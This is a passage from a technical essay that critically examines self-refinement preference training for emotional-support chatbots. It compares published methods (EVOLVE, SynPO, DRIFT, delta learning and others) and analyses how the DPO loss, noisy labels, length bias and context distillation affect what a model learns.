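Training uses the DPO loss plus the supervised loss on the chosen answer, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$. (The minus sign missing from the printed DPO loss is also missing from the objective in the SynPO paper.) The two parts pull with very different strength. Let $m$ be the DPO margin, and let $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ be the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer. Differentiating the total loss gives

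$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ell_w} = -\big(\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \gamma\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ell_l} = \beta\,\sigma(-m).$$

At the start of training, $m = 0$, so $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is 0.05. The loss pushes the chosen answer up with a weight of 1.05 and the rejected answer down with a weight of 0.05. The supervised term, which ignores the rejected answer, contributes 1.00 of the upward weight. Read literally, the formula describes supervised fine-tuning on refined answers with a small contrastive term added.

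Training software often divides the supervised term by the number of tokens, and published formulas often omit this detail. With that division, the supervised weight for a chosen answer of 40 tokens would be 0.025, half of DPO's 0.05, and the contrast between chosen and rejected answers would matter most. If the supervised term dominates instead, the substituted GPT-4 answers are more of a concern, because the model is learning to copy them.

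After training, M1 takes M0's place and writes new original and refined answers, and M2 starts from M1's parameters.

### Letting a reward model pick the winner

In the emotional-support study, the refined answer is treated as the better one because it came second. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization*, tried both that rule and an alternative, so their results give a rough estimate of how much the rule hurts performance. Their method, EVOLVE, first trains a model to revise answers. The model then writes a chain of four answers to each prompt, each revising the last. Under the position rule, the fourth answer is always chosen and the first always rejected. In the main version, a reward model scores all four, and the pairs are based on its scores.

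Both versions start from the same model and run for two rounds. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for answers that the model gives directly, without revising them:

| Model | Before the rounds | Position rule | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.1% | 28.4% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.2% | 22.2% | 39.3% |

The position rule works, but it gives Llama only about a third of the improvement that the reward model gives, and Mistral about a quarter. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that pairs made without outside supervision contain a lot of noise. M0's pairs could well be noisier, since ESConv contains no examples of revising. The comparison with the reward model calls for caution because AlpacaEval also relies on a judge model, which may share some of the reward model's preferences.

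*Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models* (Ye and Ng, 2024) also relies mainly on selection. In this method the user's preference is explicit, for example a wish for concise answers with sources. The model writes several answers, a reward model picks the best, and the model revises that one several times. The best revision becomes a training example in how to revise only if it scores higher than the answer it started from. The training is supervised and uses no rejected answers.

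In one test without a stated preference, Ye and Ng gave LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models in the emotional-support study, 32 attempts at each prompt. A single attempt had a win rate of 22.9%. Choosing the best of 32 independent attempts raised it by 10 points, to 32.9%, and replacing half of those attempts with revisions raised it another 3.8 points, to 36.7%.

The emotional-support study does not use a reward model. Ye and colleagues say that objective rewards are hard to obtain for emotional support, and accept that doing without them introduces bias and noise. An ordinary reward model also has a limitation that better data would not fix, because its score depends only on the conversation and the answer, not on who the user is. If two men send the same message about a sister and a recital, and only one of them wants advice, the reward model gives the advice the same score for both.

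### Training a refiner, or measuring the revision

SynPO, the method of Dong and colleagues, trains its refiner, a copy of the initial model, on answers from an outside model, GPT-4 Turbo. Another copy learns to write new prompts from three keywords. During training, one of the keywords is deliberately irrelevant so that the copy learns to ignore noise. It produces 50,000 prompts per round.

In every round, Dong and colleagues pair the refiner's rewrites with the initial model's answers. They add the pairs that pass the scoring model to those from earlier rounds, then train on the whole collection, starting again from the initial model. They use SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model.

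It is unclear whether pairing original answers with refined ones works better than ranking a model's own samples. Dong and colleagues report that after two rounds on Llama-3-8B, SynPO reached 23.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and ranking reached 7.7%. When Zeng and colleagues ran both kinds of method on Llama-3.1-8B, SynPO reached 23.1% after two rounds and iterative DPO, which trains on ranked samples, reached 34.1%. The two studies used different starting models and prompts, and each group found that its own method did best, so I would not put much weight on either comparison.

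A less demanding safeguard is to score each revision and keep it only if it improves on the original. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) does this for mathematical reasoning. A judge model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, gives every solution a utility $U$ between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. When a solution scores below 0.4, the model that wrote it tries to repair it without changing its overall approach, for up to five rounds or until the score reaches 0.6. A repaired solution is kept only if its utility is strictly higher than before. Most of the training pairs for this stage pair a repaired solution with the original.

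Mohsin and colleagues also use the size of the gap between the two solutions' utilities. The utilities serve as scores in the Bradley-Terry model, so a gap of 0.5 gives the better solution a 62% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 0.05 gives it 51%. The emotional-support study doesn't measure this gap, so a rewrite that changes one word counts as much as one that fixes a bad answer.

In mathematics, researchers can check the judge's scores against known answers, and here the scores correlated with correctness at 0.85. They can't do this for the man with the absent sister, because his case has no known correct answer. Each new attempt at a revision also gives the judge another chance to favour it by mistake, so a rule of this kind depends on the judge's accuracy.

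D'Oosterlinck and colleagues control how much the original and refined answers differ by having a stronger model make small corrections to a weaker model's answer. Ye and colleagues control only the relative length of the two answers. In the invented example, the refined answer shares hardly any words with the original, so the pair does not show whether the refined answer was preferred because it mentions the recital, because of its advice or because it ends with a question.

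### Rewriting the user's message

In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) refine the instruction rather than the answers. The model writes two answers to an instruction, and a reward model scores them. If the lower score falls below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the instruction on criteria such as clarity and completeness, then rewrites it. The model answers the new version. After up to three such revisions, the reward model labels the final pair.

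With DPO on Llama-3-8B, this method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 11.9% to 18.8%. Refining the answers with Self-Refine gave 11.8%, no better than the original data. Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the rewritten instructions kept the core of the task.

This method suits badly written exercises better than unstated needs. A rewritten message from the man might read, "How can I persuade my sister to share the care of our mother?", which is easier to answer well because it states the need. But Lee and colleagues store the rewritten instruction with the answers, so the model never trains on the kind of vague message real users send. Storing the original message with answers to the clarified one would be closer to what Ye and colleagues do when they leave out the reflection notes.

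### Learning from users' reactions

None of these methods needs another message from the user. Suppose the man had replied to M0's original answer, "I know I should look after myself. I just can't get my sister to see how bad it is." That reply would be real evidence of what he needed, and would show that the answer hadn't provided it.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints from users to find rejected answers. It starts from 88,920 real conversations with ChatGPT, in which GPT-4 had labelled signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction was more common, appearing in about 12% of conversations compared with 5% for satisfaction. The answer the user disliked becomes the rejected one. The model being trained then sees the whole conversation, including the complaint, and writes a new answer, which becomes the chosen one. Before the first round, the model trains on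 491 cases in which a revised answer had turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one.

After two rounds of training on all the complaints, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult real requests, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Wang and colleagues also tried pairs in which the current model wrote both answers and saw the complaint only when writing the chosen one. Training on these pairs lowered the score to 46.2. In a five-round run, DRIFT's score peaked in the fourth round and then fell slightly.

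Most of DRIFT's advantage remained when Wang and colleagues hid the user's complaint and had the model answer the original request afresh, which suggests that the advantage does not come mainly from the model using the complaint as a guide to what to write. They conclude that the benefit comes from using real failures as the rejected answers. But those answers came from other, older models, so the model may partly be learning to avoid an older chatbot's habits. DRIFT also cannot check whether the user would have liked the chosen answer.

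Kleine Buening and colleagues do without pairs altogether. They take the answer that the user received and compute the probability of each token twice, once from the conversation alone and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. Call the first probability of the $i$-th token $p_i$ and the second $q_i$. The training signal for that token is the difference between their logarithms:

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

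Suppose the model gives the word "important", in "It's important to take care of yourself too", a probability of 0.20 at first and 0.04 once it has seen the man's reply. Then $A_i = \log(0.04/0.20) = -1.61$, and training makes the word less likely in that position. If seeing the reply leaves a word's probability unchanged or raises it, training does the same. A preference pair, by contrast, provides a single judgement of the whole answer.

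Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 50,000 such interactions from 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B's score rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but it lost 1.2 points on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. They had to leave out about 6,000 conversations in which the user never wrote back, so the method learns nothing from people who gave up after one bad answer.

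Self-reflection is similar in that extra text about the user changes a model's answers, and training then teaches the model to answer that way without the text. But in self-reflection M0 writes the extra text itself, so nothing corrects a wrong guess about the man.

| Method | Rejected answer | Chosen answer | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Model's original answer | Its rewrite, or sometimes GPT-4's answer | Order of writing |
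| Zeng and colleagues, position rule | First of four answers | Fourth of four | Order of writing |
| Zeng and colleagues, main version | Lower-scoring answer in the chain | Higher-scoring answer in the chain | Reward model |
| Dong and colleagues | Initial model's answer | Separate refiner's rewrite | Refiner trained on GPT-4 Turbo's answers, plus a scoring model |
| Mohsin and colleagues | Original solution | Repaired solution | Judge model's utility score |
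| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Weaker model's answer | Stronger model's small correction | Which model made the correction |
| Lee and colleagues | Lower-scoring answer to a rewritten instruction | Higher-scoring answer to it | Reward model |
| Wang and colleagues | Answer that a real user disliked | Current model's fresh answer | User's complaint |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | None | None | User's next message, token by token |

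Ye and colleagues could not have used users' reactions instead with the data they had. In an ExTES dialogue, a language model wrote the user's next message, which responds to the dataset's answer rather than M0's. They would have needed conversations between M0 and real people in distress, and some of those people would have received poor answers so that the model could learn from their replies.

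## Whether the refined answer is the better one

The argument's third premise is that refined answers, which the method labels "chosen" by default, are usually better than the originals. If this is false, training pushes the model towards answers that are no more useful than its original ones, and possibly less useful. The method can still work with some wrong labels, but how many depends heavily on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

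### Models that nobody trained to refine

Before building EVOLVE, first released in 2025 as ARIES, Zeng and colleagues tested whether ordinary chat models can improve their own answers. They took four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and had each one answer 256 general prompts. Each model then rewrote its answer several times in a row, each time from the prompt and its previous answer. One instruction was to make the answer clearer, more accurate and more concise. Another was to analyse the answer's strengths and weaknesses before rewriting it, and the last was little more than "Please provide a better RESPONSE." Two reward models scored the answers, and Zeng and colleagues averaged the scores over three runs.

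One study found no clear evidence that the models it tested had an inherent ability to refine their answers, and some answers got worse. The emotional-support study used models of similar size from three of the same families. Its prompt is closest to the first study's instruction that asks for an analysis first, although none of the first study's three instructions tells the model to think about who the user is.

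Zeng and colleagues also ran a test on AlpacaEval 2, in which every model starts from Llama-3.1-8B and revises each answer three times:

| Training | Length-corrected win rate, direct | After refining | Raw win rate, direct | After refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.9% | 13.8% | 12.7% | 8.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then DPO | 17.9% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuning that includes refinement | 15.9% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
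| The same, then preference training that includes refinement | 19.1% | 28.8% | 18.6% | 27.1% |

The first two rows suggest that part of the decline is about length. After DPO, refining cost the model 4.1 points of raw win rate but nothing once the benchmark corrected for length. That is what one would expect if the refined answers were shorter, since the instruction asked for concise answers and the judge tends to reward long ones. So "refining makes answers worse" is probably too strong. But the corrected figures still show no real gain, and the method needs one. (There was one large exception. On a set of competition mathematics problems, refining raised the ordinary fine-tuned model from 18.2% to 29.5%, while the model with DPO slipped from 35.1% to 34.6%.)

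Earlier studies had found similar failures. Jie Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), found that models asked to review their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve and sometimes did worse. They pointed out that some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Wenda Xu and colleagues, in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), found self-bias, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly, in all six models they tested. Refinement made the text more fluent but increased the bias, while larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced it. The emotional-support study used small models and no outside feedback.

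Models still had this problem in 2025. In *RefineBench* (2025), which grades answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields against checklists, most models gained little from five turns of refining on their own, but most improved a lot when told what was missing. Even reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, kept repairing aspects they had already dealt with, and models without the checklist struggled to identify which item needed attention. A chatbot looking for an unstated need faces a very similar task, because the need is like a checklist item it cannot see, and it has to notice that the answer it just wrote leaves that item out.

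The strongest reason to expect better results in emotional support is that the original answers there are so poor. In the Self-Refine experiments, GPT-4's revised dialogue replies were preferred about three quarters of the time, while revision barely changed its mathematics scores. A model can easily improve a vague reply, for example by mentioning something the person said, without having to find a hidden mistake. M0's stock phrases leave plenty of room for such improvements. But GPT-4 is a much stronger model than M0, and these improvements may have nothing to do with what the user needs.

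### Training a model to refine

Zeng and colleagues conclude that refinement is a skill that models have to learn. They start from existing collections of preference pairs. To the usual task of writing the better answer $y_w$ in response to the prompt $x$, they add a second one, which is to write $y_w$ after seeing $x$, the worse answer $y_l$ and a refinement instruction $z$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{1} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_l, z)\big]$$

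The next stage teaches the model to prefer changes for the better. Suppose the model has answer $y_1$ in front of it and could either replace it with $y_2$ or repeat it. Define $v$ as the DPO margin between those two options:

$$v(y_1 \to y_2) = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x, y_1, z)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x, y_1, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x, y_1, z)}\right]$$

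Zeng and colleagues show that for the best possible model $v$ equals the probability that $y_2$ is preferred to $y_1$, minus one half. (The half comes from comparing an answer with itself, which it wins half the time.) If the labels are certain, $v$ should therefore be $+\tfrac12$ for a change from the worse answer to the better one, and $-\tfrac12$ for a change in the other direction. The loss penalises the squared distance from both targets:

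$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tfrac12 - v(y_l \to y_w)\big)^2 + \big(\tfrac12 + v(y_w \to y_l)\big)^2\Big]$$

The second term trains the model not to spoil an answer that is already good. M0 gets no such training and is always prompted to rewrite. The total loss is 80% $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}}$ and 20% ordinary DPO. The DPO part keeps the direct answers good, and without it both direct and refined answers ended up worse after repeated training.

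The last two rows of the table show that this works. After both stages, refining raises the length-corrected win rate by 9.7 points, compared with 0.4 points for the model with ordinary DPO. The lesson for the emotional-support study is mixed. Small models can learn to refine, but these learned from tens of thousands of pairs that somebody else had already labelled, and self-refinement was supposed to make such labels unnecessary.

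Once they had a model that could refine, Zeng and colleagues compared four ways of using it:

- In parallel sampling, the model writes several independent answers. Average quality stayed flat, as one would expect.
- In a chain, the model sees the prompt and its latest answer and rewrites it. This worked best, with steady improvement.
- When the model saw all of its earlier answers at once, quality rose at first and then fell. Zeng and colleagues blame the longer prompts.
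- When the model wrote an evaluation of its answer before rewriting it, quality improved, but by less than in the plain chain.

The last of these is the most like the emotional-support procedure, so it matters that writing the evaluation first gave worse results than rewriting straight away. Zeng and colleagues illustrate why with a word problem in which one pair of heels costs $33, another costs twice as much, and the two together cost five dollars less than a pair of boots. The boots cost $104, but the answer under review gives $94. The model evaluated this answer as factually correct and suggested adding a more detailed explanation, so a rewrite based on that feedback would be longer but still wrong.

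The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Zeng and colleagues had trained the model to rewrite answers but not to rewrite them from an evaluation. It also doesn't show whether notes about the user would help more than notes about the answer. Still, it provides no evidence that a small model benefits from writing down its assessment first.

### The evidence from the emotional-support study

Ye and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that reflection produces better answers. The first compares prompts for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct without fine-tuning. They score the model's replies with BLEU-2, which roughly measures how many of the words and two-word sequences in a reply also appear in the human supporter's reply at the same point in ESConv.

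| Prompt | What it contains | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Names of the eight support strategies | 11.29 |
| Strategy guidelines | The same, with a definition of each strategy | 14.80 |
| Self-reflection | The same, plus instructions to understand the user, pick a strategy and reply in JSON | 15.40 |

Most of the improvement came from defining the strategies. That added 3.51 points, and the self-reflection prompt added the other 0.60.

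Even the 0.60 can't be attributed to the model understanding the user, because the last prompt changes several things at once, and any of them could account for a difference of this size. For example, a separate field for the reply may stop the model from adding introductions and closing remarks, which would bring the reply's length closer to that of a human supporter's message. The model is told to understand the user's profile and needs, but the output format has fields only for the strategy and the reply. The model therefore never writes that understanding down, and the self-reflection step that produces M0's training pairs does not take place. The model also has no original answer to improve. The comparison therefore tests a prompt that resembles the method, on a model other than M0.

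BLEU also measures the wrong thing for this purpose, because it scores a reply by the wording it shares with a human reply. Suppose a human supporter had told the man who drives two hours every weekend to look after his mother, "It sounds like you have a lot on your plate. Have you talked to her about sharing the visits?" The reply "It sounds like you have a lot going on" shares a long run of words with this and adds nothing. Suggesting that he ask his sister to take one fixed weekend a month would address the same need as the human reply, but with almost none of the same words. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that measures of this kind correlate poorly with human judgements of emotional support.

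Their second piece of evidence is closer to the question, because it compares the chosen and rejected answers directly. The chosen answers were more relevant to what the user had said earlier in the dialogue. This suggests that refining makes answers less generic, which was one of the study's aims. But Ye and colleagues do not seem to explain how they calculated relevance. If they used some form of text similarity, an answer could score well by repeating back to the man that he missed the recital and that his sister says she is too busy, while still missing what he left unsaid. Some of the chosen answers are also substitutes written by GPT-4.

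One could test this directly with little effort by taking 200 pairs, removing the substituted answers, shuffling the order and asking people which answer would help the user more. If people chose the refined answer 60% of the time, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the result from chance. In the main study, people compared the finished models with each other. Their judgments are useful evidence that something in the training worked, but they don't show whether the pairs were labelled correctly.

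Zeng and colleagues came nearer to such a test with the pairs in which they had labelled answers as chosen or rejected by the order they were written. They had two reward models score both answers in every pair and counted how often the chosen answer scored higher. Refinement improved the data according to both models' scores, but the model that wrote these pairs had already been through refinement training.

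### What wrong labels do

Let $p$ now stand for the share of pairs in which the chosen answer really is better. Suppose first that the mistakes are unpredictable, so that nothing in the conversation or in the answers reveals which labels are wrong. If the model gives the better answer a DPO margin of $m$ over the worse one, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -\,p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m).$$

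The first part comes from the correctly labelled pairs and pushes $m$ up. The second comes from the wrong ones and pushes it down. The slope of the whole expression is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, which gives

$$m^* = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is a tenth of the separation between the two shifts in log-probability:

| Share of correct labels | Best-fitting margin | Separation in log-probability at $\beta = 0.1$ |
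|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 13.9 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 22.0 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Random mistakes therefore weaken the lesson without reversing it, as long as more than half of the labels are right. At 60%, the model still learns to favour better answers, though with less than a fifth of the margin it would learn at 90%. (This assumes that the model learns patterns shared by many pairs. If it memorises individual pairs, it memorises the wrong ones too.)

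EVOLVE's squared loss handles noise in a similar way, because it has a fixed target separation. For pairs labelled by a reward model, Zeng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, which puts the target at 50. For pairs labelled by the order in which the answers were written, they raised $\beta$ to 0.05, which lowers the target to 10, citing the noise in those labels.

The supervised term in the emotional-support study, by contrast, makes every chosen answer more probable, however doubtful the label. At $p = 0.6$, four in ten of the texts the model learns to copy are worse than the answers they replaced.

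Predictable mistakes are much more harmful than random ones. Suppose that M0 adds a suggestion whenever it refines an answer. The man with the absent sister is glad of one, and so are 600 of 1,000 users. The other 400 only wanted to talk, and the suggestion makes their answers worse. Across users, $p$ is therefore 0.6, but the answer with the suggestion is labelled "chosen" in all 1,000 pairs. Because the labels don't distinguish the 400 users from the rest, training fits them as if suggestions were always better, and the loss sets no upper limit on the margin in favour of suggestions. Collecting more pairs would average out random mistakes, but here it would only strengthen the model's preference for suggestions.

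An experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows how closely DPO follows a consistent label. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs of answers with controlled numbers of bold headings. Before training, the model used an average of 5.9 headings per answer. When the answer with two headings was always labelled better than the answer with three, the average dropped to 1.1. When both answers had three, the average barely changed, at 6.1.

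Mistakes in self-refinement are likely to be predictable, because the same model works from the same prompt every time. If it gets something wrong about one anxious person, it will probably make the same mistake with others.

### Whether only the difference matters

A defender of the method can reply that the refined answers only have to be better than the originals, even if they aren't good. The most careful version of this idea is the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that preference training on a pair with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$ can make the model better than the chosen answer $y_w$, even when $y_w$ is no better than what the model can already write and imitating it would be useless or harmful.

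In the simplest case, the heading experiment, the model was trained on comparisons in which an answer with three headings was always preferred to one with two. It went from 5.9 headings to 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning on the same three-heading answers instead lowered the number to 4.4. The comparisons taught the model to add headings, and it added far more than the examples contained.

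The same thing happened with general quality, but the effect was much smaller. Geng and colleagues took a preference dataset and removed the answers from models about as strong as Llama 3 or stronger. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In a larger experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the developers' own preference data, which came from much stronger models with GPT-4o as the judge.

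Nobody checked the labels one by one in that experiment either. The larger model's answer always counted as chosen, and this matched GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time. Using GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar result, 62.9. So a fixed rule for choosing the preferred answer can work well even when it differs from GPT-4o's choice about a fifth of the time.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a simple classifier. In that setting a model is a vector $\theta$, and its accuracy depends on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and the true rule. A student with accuracy $\alpha_0$ learns to prefer the labels of one teacher ($\alpha_c$) to those of a less accurate teacher ($\alpha_r$). With enough dimensions and the right amount of training, the student very probably improves if

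$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0,$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the two teachers points in the direction of the student's existing errors. This looks like bad news for self-refinement, where student and teachers are the same model and should share many errors. But the rejected answers come from the student itself, so we can put the student in place of the weaker teacher. The condition then simplifies to

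$$\kappa = \alpha_c - \alpha_0 \cos(\theta_c, \theta_0) > 0.$$

A cosine is never more than 1, so for any student better than chance, this condition holds whenever the refined answers are more accurate than the originals. If $\alpha_0$ is 0.70, $\alpha_c$ is 0.75 and the cosine is 0.95, $\kappa$ is 0.085. Errors that the original and refined answers share cancel out. For example, if M0 reassures people too quickly in both answers, the pair does not strengthen that habit. The risk comes from errors that refining adds, such as more reassurance than the original gave.

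A classifier with one true rule is very different from a chatbot that has to comfort different people differently, but the result does make the defence more precise. Self-refinement needs refined answers that are better on average, by enough to matter, even if the rewrites aren't excellent and the labels aren't perfect. The tests on untrained models call into question whether the refined answers are that much better. One can be confident beforehand that a model with twice the parameters will usually give better answers, but there are much weaker grounds for expecting a model's second answer to be better than its first.

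The size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers also matters. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5 and found that benchmark results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. But training a model to prefer the answers of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made it worse, even though the larger model's answers were better. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable during that training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

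The defence also covers only part of what Ye and colleagues do. Delta learning concerns the contrast between two answers, but their loss also includes supervised training on the chosen answer. In Geng and colleagues' main experiments, supervised training helped only when the answers came from a stronger model. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate its own answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 62.7, while training it to prefer those same answers to a weaker model's raised the score from 63.9 to 64.3. The supervised term will help only if M0's refined answers are good enough to copy, and being slightly better than a stock phrase may not be enough.

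## What a model learns from the difference between two answers

Even if the refined answers are better than the originals, the argument still depends on its fourth premise, that training teaches the model what made them better and not whatever else changed in the refinement. The trained model must also work without the notes that M0 had in its context.

### Inferring the need silently

There is good reason to think this can work, because M0's notes contain no outside information. The trained model receives the same messages from which M0 inferred that the man who looks after his mother feels guilty about his daughter. The refined answers offer some users a plan and others only sympathy, and a model can predict which only by picking up the same clues. Training on enough pairs therefore rewards a model for making the inference internally. The trained model loses the extra computation that writing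 notes provides, but an inference this simple probably doesn't need much of it.

Researchers call this kind of training context distillation. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes it as compressing knowledge from a model's context into its parameters. In the simplest version, a model writes answers with some extra text in its prompt and then trains to make those answers probable without the text. The supervised term in Ye and colleagues' loss does this, with the notes, the instructions and the original answer as the extra text.

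Seen this way, the method has a clear limit. Write $u$ for a reading of the user, and ignore the original answer for simplicity. If the supervised term were the whole loss and training succeeded completely, the trained model would give each refined answer $\tilde{y}$ the probability

$$\pi^*(\tilde{y} \mid x) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\, P(\tilde{y} \mid x, u).$$

The trained model produces a mix of the answers that M0 would write under each reading. If M0 would note guilt in 70% of its attempts and exhaustion in 30%, the trained model gives the answer for guilt 70% of the time. It makes the same guesses as M0 without writing them down, and they are right no more often. The DPO term changes the mix by pushing the model away from the original answers, but it also carries no information about which reading was correct.

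Many of the methods from 2026 are on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it writes without seeing the extra text. A copy of the model that sees the text supplies a target probability for each token. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) notes that in on-policy self-distillation the same model writes the answers and supplies the targets, and that the extra text is commonly a correct solution. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues is also on-policy and uses the user's next message as the extra text. These methods correct sentences that the model would write itself, whereas the supervised term only shows it refined answers. Unlike M0's notes, a correct solution or a user's reply also adds evidence that the model lacked.

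Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, put the other answer from the pair in the model's context during preference training. The model learns to favor the chosen answer while seeing the rejected one, and to avoid the rejected answer while seeing the chosen one. Once deployed, it responds without seeing either. They prove that the best policy that sees an alternative answer does at least as well as the best one that doesn't. This is unsurprising, since a policy can always ignore what it sees, and the proof does not cover a model that loses the alternative at deployment. They do, however, report better win rates across several methods related to DPO.

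It is less clear that the content of the extra text matters. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3-8B that replaced the correct solution in the context with solutions to other problems, general worked examples, or wrong solutions. Performance still improved substantially in each case. So a model can benefit from context distillation without learning what the context says about the problem. Perhaps any worked solution prompts a more careful style, which the model then learns. The same could be true of M0's notes, since a profile of the wrong person might still make M0 write a more specific answer, and training on that answer might appear to improve the model.

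Distillation can also leave a model worse at using the extra text. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that giving a trained model back its original hints or system prompt often lowered its performance, even on problems it already solved without them. In the emotional-support study, M1 has to write notes and use them again in the next round. If the same effect occurs there, M1's refined answers could be worse than its direct ones, and the training program would still label them "chosen".

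### Everything else in the pair

For a single pair, DPO changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $m$ is the margin. In words, each step raises the probability of every token in the chosen answer and lowers the probability of every token in the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model does not yet separate the two. In the man's pair, the step therefore favours the closing question along with the mention of the recital.

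Training favours general habits because they change the answer in the same direction in most pairs. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the refined answer adds a closing question 800 times and removes one 50 times, while it adds advice 500 times and removes it 400 times because M0 predicted that those 400 people wanted to be heard. The net push towards closing questions is 750 pairs, but the net push towards advice is only 100. The model should learn which people want advice and which want to be heard, which requires connecting the answer to details of the conversation. It can learn this, but it learns the simple habit first, and that weakens the remaining training signal. Once closing questions alone have raised a pair's margin to 2, that pair has about a quarter of its initial influence.

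The pairs may also teach the model the definitions of the eight support strategies, which have nothing to do with the user. The prompt for refined answers includes these definitions, and the pairs would teach them if M0 does not also see them when it writes its original answer. Ye and colleagues do not make clear whether it does. The definitions accounted for most of the improvement in the prompt comparison on the untrained LLaMA model.

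### Length

DPO adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so an answer's length affects how much its total changes. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.02, a 20-token answer gains 0.4 and a 40-token answer gains 0.8. When the chosen answer is usually the longer one, the model can widen the margin on many pairs by learning to write longer answers.

Length-regularised DPO corrects for this by changing the goal. It subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the model should maximise. Writing $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer and repeating the DPO derivation with the penalty included gives a new margin:

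$$m = \beta\,(s_w - s_l) + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

The plus sign accounts for the part of the preference that length already explains. With $\alpha = 0.02$, a pair whose chosen answer is 20 tokens longer starts with a margin of 0.4 and an influence of 0.40 instead of 0.50. A pair whose chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter starts with a margin of −0.4 and an influence of 0.60. The model therefore learns about one and a half times as much from the pair whose chosen answer is shorter.

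The emotional-support study's length filter removes pairs with extreme differences in length, but it would still allow every chosen answer to be 1.9 times as long as the rejected one. Length-regularised DPO would not fully remove this length bias, because the study's supervised loss term would still train the model to copy the longer answers.

Ye and colleagues do not seem to report the length of the trained models' answers, but two of their measures of overlap with human replies suggest that the answers got longer. METEOR mostly rewards covering the words in the human reply, while ROUGE-L, as researchers usually compute it, also penalises surplus words. On LLaMA, METEOR rose from 13.37 for M0 to 15.77 for M2, while ROUGE-L fell from 16.72 to 15.50. Both measures moved in the same directions on Qwen and Mistral. The untrained LLaMA, whose answers Ye and colleagues describe as verbose, shows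 a stronger form of this pattern, scoring 16.14 on METEOR and 10.43 on ROUGE-L. Other changes in wording could also produce the pattern, so it is only weak evidence of longer answers.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The chosen answer can lose probability even while DPO's loss is falling. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse than the chosen one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the effect also appears on test data, which the model did not train on.

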